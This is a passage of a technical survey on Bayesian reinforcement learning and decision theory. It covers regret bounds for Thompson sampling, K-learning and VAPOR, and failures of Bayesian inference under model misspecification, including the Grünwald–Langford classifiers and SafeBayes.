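Ye also uses the posterior to compare classes of rules. In data on 9,223 applicants to a US job training programme, the posterior probability that small decision trees can achieve more welfare than linear rules was 94.8%. In an experiment on subsidised bednets with 1,098 households in Kenya, it was 91.6%, although the estimated gain was small. A high posterior probability that one class is better thus doesn't imply that choosing the other would lose much welfare.

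There is also reason to discount these probabilities, because in each draw the method takes the maximum of noisy welfare estimates. Such maxima tend to be too high, particularly in classes with more ways to fit noise. In the job training data, the ordinary estimates of optimal welfare lay at the 31st and 23rd percentiles of the posterior. The posterior may well be too high, since the ordinary estimates are themselves maxima over a sample and so overstate the optimum on average. Ye suggests instead that the ordinary estimates may be too low, but does prove that, with enough data, the comparison picks the right class whenever one is strictly better.

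### From errors in the dynamics to regret

In longer tasks, an environment posterior also has to describe how actions change the state. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything out before deployment. The paper's method, SOReL, computes a posterior over models of the dynamics and trains a policy to maximise the expected return averaged over that posterior.

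Their regret bound depends on the posterior information loss (PIL). To obtain it, one takes the KL divergence from the true dynamics to those of a model drawn from the posterior, then averages over the posterior and over the states and actions that a policy visits. If future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step and R is the largest possible regret, which is the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, then

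regret ≤ 2R · √(1 − exp(−PIL/(1 − γ))),

with the PIL taken for whichever policy makes it largest.

When the horizon is long, the bound is useful only if the PIL is very small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, R is 100, and the bound falls below 100 only if the PIL is under 0.0029 nats. The PIL has to be about 0.000025 nats to guarantee a regret of at most 10. For models with Gaussian noise, the PIL is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of predictions across the posterior, all divided by twice the noise variance. If the squared error and the variance are equal, a PIL of 0.0029 nats means the average prediction is off by only about 5% of the noise's standard deviation.

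Fellows and colleagues then show how fast the bound shrinks in regular models. They assume that the model class contains the true dynamics, that its d parameters are identifiable and that the posterior becomes approximately normal. The PIL then falls in proportion to d/N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, and the expected regret relative to R is of order √(d/((1 − γ)N)). If the PIL were exactly d/N, with ten parameters and γ = 0.99, the bound would become informative only after about 3,500 transitions, and guaranteeing a regret of at most 10 would take 400,000. Neural networks are singular, so they don't meet the identifiability assumption.

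The data must also cover what every candidate policy might do, because the bound uses the worst policy's PIL. In practice, Fellows and colleagues estimate the prediction error on the recorded data, so the PIL they compute is not the quantity in the theorem. They tune the model by choosing settings that make this estimated PIL small while keeping its two parts roughly equal. A large error with a small variance indicates that the posterior is confident and wrong.

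The SOReL paper tests its method in five simulated environments, with three random seeds each, on its own datasets, which were collected to cover a wide range of states and actions. The median return across models drawn from the posterior predicted the return after deployment with less than a quarter of the average absolute error of an existing offline policy evaluation method. Where coverage is limited, the paper recommends keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour and acknowledges that value estimates are then biased.

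## Is the policy most likely to be optimal the one to follow?

An environment posterior gives each policy a probability of being optimal, which is the total probability of the environments where no other policy does better. Unlike a weight in a Gibbs posterior, this is a real probability about the world. But it is a poor guide to regret, because a policy that is never optimal can have lower expected regret than any policy that might be optimal.

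### Three ways to choose

Suppose three environments have posterior probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Each has a specialist policy that earns a reward of 1 in that environment and 0 in the other two. A fourth policy, the hedge, earns 0.8 in all three.

| Policy | Probability of being optimal | Expected return | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Specialist 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
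| Specialist 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Hedge | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A policy's probability of being optimal doesn't depend on how much it loses when it isn't optimal. Specialist 1 loses everything in 60% of cases, while the hedge always loses 0.2, so Specialist 1 would need a probability of being optimal above 0.8 to have the lower expected regret. Without the hedge, every wrong choice would lose the same amount, as Schwarz assumed for models, and the policy most likely to be optimal would also have the least expected regret.

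The best policy for the most probable environment can differ from both the policy most likely to be optimal and the policy with the least expected regret. Suppose one specialist earns 1 in both of the less probable environments. That specialist is then optimal with probability 0.60 and has an expected regret of 0.40. Specialist 1 is still the best policy for the most probable environment, with an expected regret of 0.60, and the hedge still has the least expected regret, 0.20.

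Another weakness of choosing the most probable environment is that the result depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we split the first environment in the original example in two by wall colour, each half has a probability of 0.20. The second environment is then the most probable, although nothing relevant to the agent has changed. The split doesn't affect any policy's expected regret or its probability of being optimal.

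### Why an agent might still sample from the posterior

For a single round, the hedge is the right choice. But it earns 0.8 in every environment, so an agent that follows it never learns which environment it is in and earns 0.2 less than the optimal policy in every round.

Thompson sampling draws an environment from the posterior in each round and acts optimally for it. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, also call it probability matching, because it takes each action with the posterior probability that the action is optimal. In the example, its expected regret in the first round is 0.655, higher than that of the hedge or specialist 1. But a reward of 1 identifies the environment, and a reward of 0 rules out one environment. Its expected cumulative regret therefore never exceeds 0.97, while the hedge's reaches 1 after five rounds.

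This advantage comes entirely from information. If the environment changed at random in every round, past rewards would not help predict the next one, and Thompson sampling would keep losing 0.655 per round.

Other strategies can get the information more efficiently than Thompson sampling. An agent that tries the specialists in order of probability has an expected total regret of 0.85, which is the least possible over five or more rounds. Suppose there is also an action that earns 0.7 everywhere and reveals the environment. Taking it once results in a total regret of only 0.3, but Thompson sampling never takes it because it isn't optimal in any environment.

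### How entropy limits the regret of Thompson sampling

Russo and Van Roy's analysis relates the regret in each round to what the agent learns about A*, the optimal action. They measure uncertainty about A* by its entropy, H(A*), which is the average of log(1/probability). Their information ratio is

(expected regret in the round)² / (expected fall in the entropy of A*).

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information about the optimum. In the first round of the example, the squared regret is 0.429 and the expected fall in entropy is 0.636 nats, so the ratio is 0.67.

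Suppose the ratio never exceeds Γ. A round that yields information I then has an expected regret of at most √(ΓI). The expected information from all rounds can't exceed H(A*), since entropy can't fall below zero. For a fixed total, the sum of the square roots is greatest when every round yields the same amount, so over T rounds

Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ · H(A*) · T).

What remains is to find Γ. In a K-armed bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among K actions and sees only the reward of the action it took. Russo and Van Roy prove that Γ is at most K/2 if rewards lie in an interval of length 1. The reason is that learning which action is best can change an action's expected reward substantially only if it also changes the distribution of observations from that action. The bound becomes

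Bayesian regret ≤ √(K · H(A*) · T / 2).

The three-environment example has K = 3, because Thompson sampling never uses the hedge, and H(A*) is 1.08 nats. The regret bound after 100 rounds is 12.7, far above the actual regret of 0.97, because the bound must also hold when rewards are noisy.

The prior affects the bound through the entropy H(A*). With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and equal prior probabilities, the entropy is 2.3 nats and the bound is 339. If the prior gives one action a 99% chance of being the best and divides the rest equally among the others, the entropy is 0.078 nats and the bound is 62. As the agent becomes certain of the best action, the bound goes to zero.

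If the agent also sees what the other actions would have earned, Γ is at most 1/2, whatever the number of actions. The bound is then √(H(A*)T/2). The bound for exponential weights has the same form, but with log(1/φ(w)), the code length of one policy, in place of H(A*), the average code length of the optimal action. When expected reward is a linear function of d known features, Γ is at most d/2, because one action's reward also gives information about the others.

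Entropy isn't always the right measure of difficulty. It can be infinite when there are infinitely many actions, even though Thompson sampling can still do well. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) extends the method to give bounds for linear problems that stay sharp when there are many actions. Russo and Van Roy also cite a bound of 14√(KT), which doesn't depend on the entropy, but their own bound is smaller whenever H(A*) is below 392 nats, which is true for any number of actions one could list.

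All these bounds are averages over the prior. In the case with 99% confidence, they allow a regret of thousands in the 1% of environments where the favoured action isn't the best. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) shows that Thompson sampling does not satisfy high-probability regret bounds.

The prior may also be wrong. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, notes that a wrong prior multiplies Bayesian regret by a factor that depends on the ratio of the true prior to the assumed one. If an environment with an assumed probability of 0.25 really occurs half the time, and no other is underestimated by a larger factor, the bound at most doubles. If the assumed probability is zero, there is no guarantee.

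### Entropy over whole environments

In longer tasks, an agent has to learn how its actions change the state, and there may be very many possible environments. Kosoy had earlier derived a regret bound that grew as a power of the number of hypotheses. For deterministic environments, *Entropic Regret I* replaces that number with the entropy of the prior, again using Thompson sampling.

Suppose infinitely many hypotheses have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The entropy of this prior is only 2 bits. A prior that favours simple hypotheses can therefore give a useful regret bound even when a bound based on the number of hypotheses is useless. Like Russo and Van Roy's bound, it applies to average regret when the prior is right. It doesn't show that a simple hypothesis is true or that its best policy is safe to follow.

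Russo and Van Roy's entropy measures only uncertainty about the best action, while Kosoy's measures uncertainty about the environment. If 2²⁰ equally probable environments have only two optimal actions between them, the entropy of the environment is 13.86 nats, but the entropy of the optimal action is at most 0.69 nats.

Kosoy's bound also depends on the "prediction dimension" of the hypotheses, which limits how often the agent can face a new question. This dimension is the length of the longest sequence of situations where, for each situation, some two hypotheses agree about all the earlier ones but disagree about that one. In the three-environment example it is 2, because the results of any two specialists determine the result of the third.

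The prediction dimension of the transitions can be small even when the number of states is huge. Kosoy considers cellular automata, in which the same local rule updates every cell of a grid. A grid of 100 binary cells has 2¹⁰⁰ states. But if each cell's next value depends only on itself and two neighbours, the rule has eight entries for each action, so the dimension is at most eight times the number of actions.

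In one version of the theorem, the environment resets at regular intervals. Another version has no resets but assumes there are no traps, meaning no action can permanently reduce what the agent can earn. *Dimensional regret without resets*, a follow-up, gives the average regret rates as √(1 − γ) with resets and the cube root of 1 − γ without them, where γ is the discount factor. With an effective horizon of 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the average regret is about 0.01 with resets and 0.046 without. The follow-up also reports difficulties in extending the entropy bound to random environments and derives a different bound based on dimensions.

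### What control as inference leaves out

Standard control as inference makes actions with a higher expected reward exponentially more probable. It averages over the environment posterior before taking the exponential, so it can't distinguish an action known to give a reward of 0 from one whose reward is equally likely to be 2 or −2. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu build an example around this difference in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*.

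Their agent has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 always gives 2 or always gives −2, and the others give slightly less than 1. The agent knows everything except the sign of action 2's reward. If it tries action 2 in the first round, it has no regret if the reward is 2 and a regret of 3 if the reward is −2, and it can choose the best action from then on. If the two rewards are equally likely, its expected total regret is 1.5, the lowest possible when there are enough rounds.

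Trying action 2 can be right even when it is unlikely to be the best action. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu show that action 2 is the best first move whenever its probability of being optimal, multiplied by the number of rounds, exceeds 3. If that probability is 1%, about 300 rounds are enough to justify trying it, even though action 1 has a 99% chance of being optimal and a far higher expected reward in the next round.

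With equal probabilities, Thompson sampling has an expected regret of 2. It starts with action 1 half the time, which gives it no information, but it soon tries action 2. Soft Q-learning, an algorithm derived from control as inference, assigns action 2 an expected reward of 0 and so is more likely to choose any other action. With N = 100 and β = 1, it takes about 270 rounds on average to try action 2 once. Its regret grows with N even for the most favourable β. However, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu acknowledge that algorithms of this kind do very well when exploration isn't the bottleneck.

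### K-learning

The repair they propose is K-learning, which O'Donoghue had introduced earlier. It takes the exponential before averaging over the posterior. If Q is the unknown value of an action, soft Q-learning scores the action by the mean of Q, while K-learning scores it by

(1/β) · log E[exp(βQ)].

For action 2, this score is 1.33 at β = 1, which is already above the reward of 1 from action 1. The table shows how often each method takes action 2 in the first round when N = 100.

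| β | Soft Q-learning | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.007% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.00005% | 99% |

Levine identified this risk-seeking average as a fault when outcomes are random, but it is useful here because the agent can remove the uncertainty it applies to. A gamble with random outcomes keeps producing losses, whereas the agent needs to discover only once that action 2 yields −2. For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ + βσ²/2, and the bonus βσ²/2 disappears as the agent learns the action's value.

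In a task with many steps, the exact score is hard to compute, so O'Donoghue calculates an upper bound by working backwards from the end of the episode and adding a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. This works because the exponential is the only utility function for which the score of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their scores. If β rises on a suitable schedule, the Bayesian regret is at most of order L√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. In the conference version, O'Donoghue counted the states separately at each step, so the bound has L^(3/2) in place of L.

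K-learning's regret in the example with one unknown action is at most 2.2, close to that of Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the true probability that it is optimal, and O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu give a general bound on the divergence from these probabilities to K-learning's policy. This divergence would be infinite if the policy gave zero probability to an action that might be optimal, so K-learning eventually tries every such action.

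*EUBRL* (2025) instead adds a hidden variable for whether the agent is uncertain. The agent's reward then comes mainly from exploring where its uncertainty is high, and from the estimated reward where it is confident. This avoids adding an exploration bonus to a reward estimate that may be unreliable.

### The probability that a whole course of action is optimal

Even correct probabilities of optimality can produce a bad policy if the agent samples actions from them separately at each step. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue show this in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* with a chain of states. At each state the agent can move right for a tiny negative reward or leave for a reward of zero. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent learns which by reaching it once.

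Moving right is optimal with probability ½ at every state. An agent that draws a fresh action from these probabilities at each state will probably leave before the end. If the end is 20 moves away, the agent needs about a million episodes to reach it. Leaving halfway is not optimal in either environment, because the agent should go all the way if the last state gives a reward of 1 and leave immediately if it doesn't.

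The agent can fix this by choosing each action with the probability that it is optimal, given that all the earlier actions were. Once it has moved right, it keeps moving right with probability 1, and it reaches the end after two episodes on average. Thompson sampling achieves the same result by drawing one environment from the posterior and following that environment's optimal policy for the whole episode. Averaged over its draws, it visits each state and takes each action there with the posterior probability that the optimal policy does so.

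These probabilities are usually too expensive to compute, so Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue propose an approximation called VAPOR. It chooses how often to visit each state and action, λ, to maximise the sum of

λ · (expected reward + σ√(−2 log λ)),

where σ measures the uncertainty about the reward. With σ = 0.1, the bonus is 0.12 for a pair that the agent visits half the time and 0.30 for one that it visits 1% of the time. K-learning is nearly the special case in which every state and action has the same temperature.

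VAPOR has the same regret bound as K-learning, up to logarithmic factors, and needs only one episode on the chain. In experiments on a grid that requires long sequences of correct moves, it learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. A simplified version for neural networks, tested on 57 Atari games, reached the peak score of a standard agent in about half as many frames. The regret guarantee covers this version only with a suitable schedule of uncertainties, so the Atari result is evidence that the method works in practice but does not test the theorem.

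### Accepting some regret to learn less

Thompson sampling keeps looking for the optimum even when the search loses more reward than finding it would gain. Suppose there are 10,000 actions with fixed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent learns an action's reward by trying it once. In nearly every sample from the posterior, some untried action has a higher reward than the best one found so far. Thompson sampling therefore tries a new action in almost every round, and its regret over 1,000 rounds is about 500. An agent that stops searching at the first action with a reward of at least 0.99 has an expected regret of only about 55.

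*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) extends this idea, known as satisficing, to tasks with many steps. Its example combines many smaller environments, with rewards of at most 1 in the first, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. An agent using Thompson sampling tries to learn all of them, including those that hardly affect the return.

Their method first draws an environment from the posterior and then replaces it with a simplified one, for which it computes the optimal policy. The designer sets a limit D on the expected distortion, which is the squared error that the simplification causes in one-step calculations of value. Among the simplifications within this limit, the method uses the one that retains the least information about the true environment. If R(D) is that amount of information and each of T episodes has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, then

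Bayesian regret ≤ √(Γ · R(D) · T) + 2TH√D.

The first term is the regret from learning the simplified environment. The second is the regret the designer accepts by not learning the true environment, and it grows with every episode.

For example, suppose H = 10 and Γ = 100. Learning the environment exactly takes 10,000 nats, while learning a simplification with D = 0.000001 takes 100. After 10,000 episodes, the regret bound for the exact target is 100,000, which is no better than earning nothing. The bound for the simplified target is 10,200, of which only 200 is accepted regret. The simplified target adds up to 0.02 regret per episode indefinitely, but its bound stays lower for about 2 billion episodes.

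Like a complexity penalty, this method favours a simple option with higher long-run regret, but here the designer limits that regret directly by setting D.

A designer who knows how much information an agent can retain, but not what regret to accept, can fix R at that amount and use the smallest distortion it allows. Both forms of the guarantee assume that the information ratio has an upper limit Γ, but Arumugam and Van Roy leave the proof to future work. They suggest a value of about H², up to logarithmic factors, by comparison with known bounds for Thompson sampling. How to compute the simplified environments in large problems is also an open question.

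## Can a posterior concentrate while regret stays high?

A complexity penalty delays the switch to a better policy, but enough data will outweigh it. More data of the same kind don't help if the learner's set of models leaves out the true environment, or if the learner's own actions keep it from seeing the data it needs. In both cases, the learner can grow more confident in its predictions and still lose the same amount of reward in every round.

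### A model that predicts better and acts worse

Suppose a prize is behind the left door in 70% of rounds and behind the right door in the rest. A bell unrelated to the prize rings in every round. After choosing a door, the agent sees what was behind both. The agent has two models. Model 1 correctly gives the bell a 100% chance of ringing, but gives the left door only a 48% chance of hiding the prize. Model 2 has the correct 70% for the left door, but gives the bell only a 74% chance of ringing.

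For model 1, which is wrong only about the prize, the KL divergence from the truth to the model is 0.7 log(0.7/0.48) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.52), or about 0.1 nats per round. For model 2, which is wrong only about the bell, it is log(1/0.74), or about 0.3 nats per round. The log odds in favour of model 1 therefore rise by about 0.2 per round on average, so over n rounds the odds grow roughly as exp(0.2n).

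Under model 1, the best policy is to go right. Going right actually earns 0.3 per round, while going left earns 0.7, so the regret is 0.4 per round. After 50 rounds, the odds for model 1 are about 22,000 to 1 and the total regret is 20 prizes. Even if the prior had favoured model 2 by a million to one, model 1 would have become more probable after about 69 rounds. Lowering β only slows this down, because the odds then grow as exp(0.2βn), where n is the number of rounds.

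If the agent scored the models only on the prize, the odds in favour of model 2 would grow as exp(0.1n). But the likelihood depends on every detail of the data, including details that don't affect any decision.

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general theory, which goes back to Berk (1966). For models with finitely many parameters, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed that, under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the parameters with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The posterior keeps narrowing as data accumulate, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is right. Its width also doesn't match how much the estimate would vary from one dataset to another. Jewson adds that more data reduces the prior's influence but generally not the effect of misspecification.

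Rare events can determine which model is nearest, because log loss has no upper limit. Suppose the bell fails in 1% of rounds and model 2 is now right about everything except this failure, to which it gives a probability of 10⁻¹³. Its divergence is then 0.24 nats per round, so a model that is right about the bell but wrong about the prize by 0.1 nats per round is still nearer.

### Classifiers that fit by luck

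Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, show that the posterior may fail to concentrate on the model nearest in KL divergence, even when that model gives the best decisions. They study classifiers, which predict a label of 0 or 1 from an input. A classifier is a policy with one choice per episode, and its regret is its error rate minus the lowest error rate of any classifier in the set.

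A classifier gives no probabilities, so Bayes' theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Grünwald and Langford use a standard conversion that pairs each classifier with a noise rate θ and assumes it errs with probability θ on every input. If the best classifier errs less than half the time, the model nearest to the true distribution in KL divergence is that classifier paired with its true error rate.

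The construction has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Each classifier outputs its own binary feature of the input as the label. Suppose the good classifier's feature is wrong 20% of the time. For the bad classifiers, 40% of examples are easy, and all their features are right. The other 60% are hard, and each bad classifier's feature is right with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Every bad classifier therefore has an error rate of 30%.

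About 600 of the first 1,000 examples are hard. A given bad classifier gets all of these right with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so one of roughly the first 2⁶⁰⁰ bad classifiers has probably made no errors. If the prior falls only slightly faster than 1/k for the kth classifier, identifying this one takes about 600 bits, plus smaller terms, and encoding the labels then takes no more. The good classifier has a short description, but because it makes errors, encoding the labels takes 0.722 bits each, or 722 bits in total. MDL therefore selects the bad classifier, which also has more posterior probability than the good one.

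More data will reveal that classifier's errors. But after 2,000 examples, another of the first 2¹²⁰⁰ classifiers has made no errors, and the comparison is 1,200 bits against 1,444. The most probable classifier keeps changing, but the regret stays at 0.1 for all large samples.

If the good classifier has error rate μ, the bad ones can have any error rate from μ up to, but not including, H(μ)/2, where H(μ) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability μ. The gap is largest at μ = 0.2, where it approaches 0.161. These limits apply to MDL and to following the most probable classifier. For full Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior, Grünwald and Langford prove a gap of up to 0.059. They suspect that the limit is again 0.161, as they had stated in an earlier version.

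They also limit how badly full Bayesian prediction can do. Each time it picks the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most ½, so its log loss is at least 1 bit. Its total log loss over m examples is at most mH(μ) plus smaller terms, because the good classifier is part of the mixture. Its average error rate is therefore at most about H(μ). For μ = 0.05 this bound is 0.29, almost six times the error rate of the best classifier.

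### What the construction needs

The set of classifiers has to be infinite for regret to stay high. With N classifiers, it takes on the order of log N examples to rule out those that did well by luck. More generally, the posterior finds the best classifier if the set has a finite VC dimension.

The prior must also fall slowly. If it falls as 1/k² instead of 1/k, describing a lucky classifier takes twice as many bits, and the largest gap the construction can produce drops from 0.161 to about 0.022. Even giving the good classifier 99% of the prior mass doesn't prevent the failure, because this adds a fixed number of bits to the description of every bad classifier, while the bad classifiers' advantage grows with the number of examples.

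The failure also depends on the false assumption that errors are independent of the input. If a classifier in the set and a noise rate described the labels correctly, that classifier's posterior probability would approach 1, which Grünwald and Langford derive from a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. Bayesian prediction can fail even when the prior over classifiers is right. The 2007 version includes a case where the learning problem is chosen at random, each classifier is the best one exactly as often as the prior implies, and the failure still occurs.

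A learner with the same prior can avoid this failure by minimising the upper bound for countable sets from Alquier's introduction, which Grünwald and Langford call the Occam's razor bound. They allow the bound to fail with probability at most 1/m after m examples. With 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier has an observed error of zero and a penalty of 0.46. If the good classifier has half the prior mass, its error of 0.20 and penalty of 0.06 sum to 0.26, so the learner chooses it. As m grows, the error rate of the learner's choice approaches the best in the set, for every prior that gives each classifier positive probability.

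One might instead add all mixtures of the models to the set, which would make the posterior converge. But Grünwald and Langford point out that the nearest mixture in KL divergence may classify worse than the best single classifier. They also concede that people have mostly used their conversion for classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks. Whether a similar construction exists for those is an open question.

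### The same failure in linear regression

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the failure in a more ordinary problem. They generated data in which Y was 0.1 times the sum of four inputs, plus noise. The learner averaged over linear models that used the first p inputs, with p from 0 to 50. In one experiment, the noise variance was 1/40 throughout, as the models assumed. In the other, they replaced about half of the observations, chosen by coin toss, with points where all the inputs and Y were exactly zero. The remaining observations had a noise variance of 1/20, so the average variance stayed the same.

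The models in the second experiment are misspecified because they assume the same noise variance everywhere. But one of them still has the correct coefficients for the four inputs, and that model is the nearest in KL divergence and has the lowest squared error.

With constant noise, ordinary Bayesian inference performed very well, and raising the maximum number of inputs to 100 made no difference. With the zero points, the posterior moved to models with many irrelevant inputs. Over the first 100 observations, the expected squared error of the posterior's predictions averaged about three times the lowest achievable, and was larger than the posterior itself predicted. The posterior eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never recover with infinitely many inputs, which the experiments suggest but can't prove.

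The zero points lie exactly on the correct regression line, but they probably cause harm by favouring models with a small noise variance. Any linear model with an intercept near zero predicts these points almost perfectly, whatever its other coefficients are. A model with many inputs can also fit the noisy points closely enough to make a small variance plausible there. The posterior then averages over many such models, which agree at the zero points and disagree elsewhere, so their average predictive distribution is narrow at the zero points and broad elsewhere. This matches the data better than any single linear model can.

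Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The mixture can have a lower log loss than the best single model, even though most of its components predict badly. This can't happen if the set of models is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its models. Ordinary Bayesian inference works well on these data if the only goal is a low log loss, but it leads to worse squared error and makes the learner's estimate of its own accuracy less reliable.

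### Learning β from the data

Their remedy, SafeBayes, lowers β when the posterior relies on averaging models that disagree. It tries a list of values, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the observations so far, and records the expected log loss on the next observation for a single model drawn from that posterior. It then chooses the value with the lowest total loss.

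Choosing β by the evidence would instead count the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose two equally probable models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the next observation. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, but the average of their separate losses, which SafeBayes uses, is 1.20. If both models had assigned 0.5, the two losses would be equal. Unlike the evidence, SafeBayes therefore penalizes disagreement between the models.

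SafeBayes predicted slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference when the noise was constant and far better when the zero points were present. With those points it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error, as expected when half of them carry little information. Choosing β by maximising the evidence or by cross-validation with the log loss failed, but cross-validation with the squared error worked. The BIC and cross-validation also had severe problems when Grünwald and van Ommen used them to choose the number of inputs.

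In a further experiment with a single model that included all 50 inputs, SafeBayes had lower squared error than ordinary Bayesian inference even when the noise was constant. The prior allowed for much larger coefficients than the true ones, and a lower β partly made up for this.

The proof behind SafeBayes covers fewer cases than the experiments. It requires a fixed limit on the ratio of the probabilities that any two models assign to an observation, and normal distributions violate this condition. It also applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, not to the final posterior. In a supplement to the 2017 version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen call reliance on the method beyond these conditions "a leap of faith". They also note that the chosen β depends on the order of the data. The regression data were artificial, and in the 2014 version they say that further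 study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur with real data.

### When the decision loss avoids the problem

SafeBayes can't help in the bell example. Model 1 has the lower log loss even without averaging, so there is no disagreement for a lower β to remove. When the best model in KL divergence isn't the best for the task, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend a Gibbs posterior based on the decision's loss. Here, that posterior compares the policies by the prizes they would have won, so the bell has no effect. With β = 1, the odds in favour of going left grow as exp(0.4n).

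Suppose a learner must predict Y with a single number and is scored by absolute error. Y is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 otherwise. A model with normal noise leads the learner to predict the mean, 4, which gives an average error of 4.8. Predicting the median, 0, gives an average error of 4. With more data, the normal model's posterior concentrates on the mean, so the regret stays near 0.8. A Gibbs posterior based on absolute error concentrates on the median instead.

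The choice of β also matters for Grünwald and Langford's classifiers. Their likelihood already depends on the number of errors and corresponds to a β of log((1 − θ)/θ). But each classifier has its own θ, so one that has made no errors can have θ = 0, which makes β infinite. If β is instead fixed at 1 for every classifier and errors are counted as the loss, the good classifier ends up with most of the posterior in the example with error rates of 20% and 30%. Its free energy grows by 0.20 per example, and that of all the bad classifiers together grows by at least 0.23. At β = 2, these growth rates are 0.40 and 0.34, so with a slowly falling prior the bad classifiers together again end up with most of the posterior.

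The decision loss therefore avoids the problem when the learner can estimate that loss from the data for every candidate policy and β is small enough. Under the conditions of the PAC-Bayes bounds, a β that shrinks as 1/√n is small enough for a fixed comparison policy with positive prior probability, whatever process generates the data.

A posterior built for one loss may be useless for another. In the absolute-loss example, no single number is both the mean and the median. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how to handle several unrelated tasks at once. Jewson notes that many alternative losses also use the data less efficiently when the model is right.

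### An arm that the learner never tries

So far, the learner's choices have had no effect on what it observed. Now suppose an agent chooses between two arms and sees only the reward of the arm it takes. The known arm gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown arm either always gives 0.9, with prior probability 0.1, or always gives 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.18, so an agent that maximises immediate expected reward always takes the known arm. If the unknown arm gives 0.9, the agent gets 0.4 less than it could in every round. The true environment has positive prior probability, but the agent's observations never change that probability.

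Here the environment posterior stays equal to the prior. A policy posterior can nevertheless concentrate completely, even though the data contain no information about the unknown arm. If one estimates returns by importance sampling from this agent's data, every round gets a weight of 0 when evaluating the unknown arm, because that policy would never have taken the recorded action. Its estimated return is therefore 0, compared with 0.5 for the known arm. With β = 1, the odds in favour of the known arm grow as exp(0.5n), whether or not it is better. If one recorded costs of 1 − reward instead, the unknown arm would have an estimated cost of 0, and the odds would grow just as fast in favour of the unknown arm.

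Planning ahead can solve the problem, but only for a patient agent. Trying the unknown arm once lowers the expected reward in that round by 0.32 and raises it by 0.04 in each later round. The trial is worthwhile if more than eight rounds remain afterwards. With infinitely many rounds and a discount factor γ, it is worthwhile only if γ exceeds 8/9. An agent with γ = 0.85 therefore never tries the arm, and this choice maximizes its expected discounted reward.

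Random rewards can also make an agent abandon a good arm that it has tried. Suppose the unknown arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it is good and 0.1 if it is bad, and the agent initially gives it a 60% chance of being good. Its expected reward is 0.58, so an agent that maximises immediate reward tries it first. But if failures ever outnumber successes, the probability that the arm is good falls to 1/7 and the agent switches permanently to the known arm. This happens with probability 1/9 even if the arm is good.

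Economists call this incomplete learning. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing*, Rothschild (1974) studied a seller who can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. He showed that a seller who discounts future profits and plans optimally still has a positive probability of settling on the worse price forever.

Data recorded under an earlier policy can cause a similar problem even when every action has been tried. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi, 2026) studies policies that choose which medical tests to run before predicting a disease. A common objective rewards a policy for reducing the entropy of the prediction, but that entropy includes the learner's uncertainty about tests that doctors have rarely used.

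Suppose the learner thinks a positive result is equally likely to mean a 90% or a 10% chance of disease. The averaged prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the test looks useless. Under either hypothesis, the entropy would be only 0.33 nats. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore average the entropy over the hypotheses instead of taking the entropy of the averaged prediction. They still have to assume the earlier policy had some chance of collecting every combination of tests the new policy would use.

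### Predictions that are right only on the path taken

Blackwell and Dubins (1962), in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*, proved that a Bayesian's predictions about the whole future approach the true probabilities if the prior gives positive probability to every event that can really happen, which a positive prior on the true hypothesis guarantees. For an agent, however, the theorem covers only predictions about what will happen under the policy it follows. The agent that keeps taking the known arm correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 in every round, but its belief about the unknown arm can stay as wrong as it was at the start.

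In classification with a correct model, the theorem leads to the best decision because the learner sees the true label whichever label it predicts. The theorem does not guarantee this for an agent that sees only the results of its own actions. It may not apply if the true environment is outside the agent's set of models, as in the bell example.

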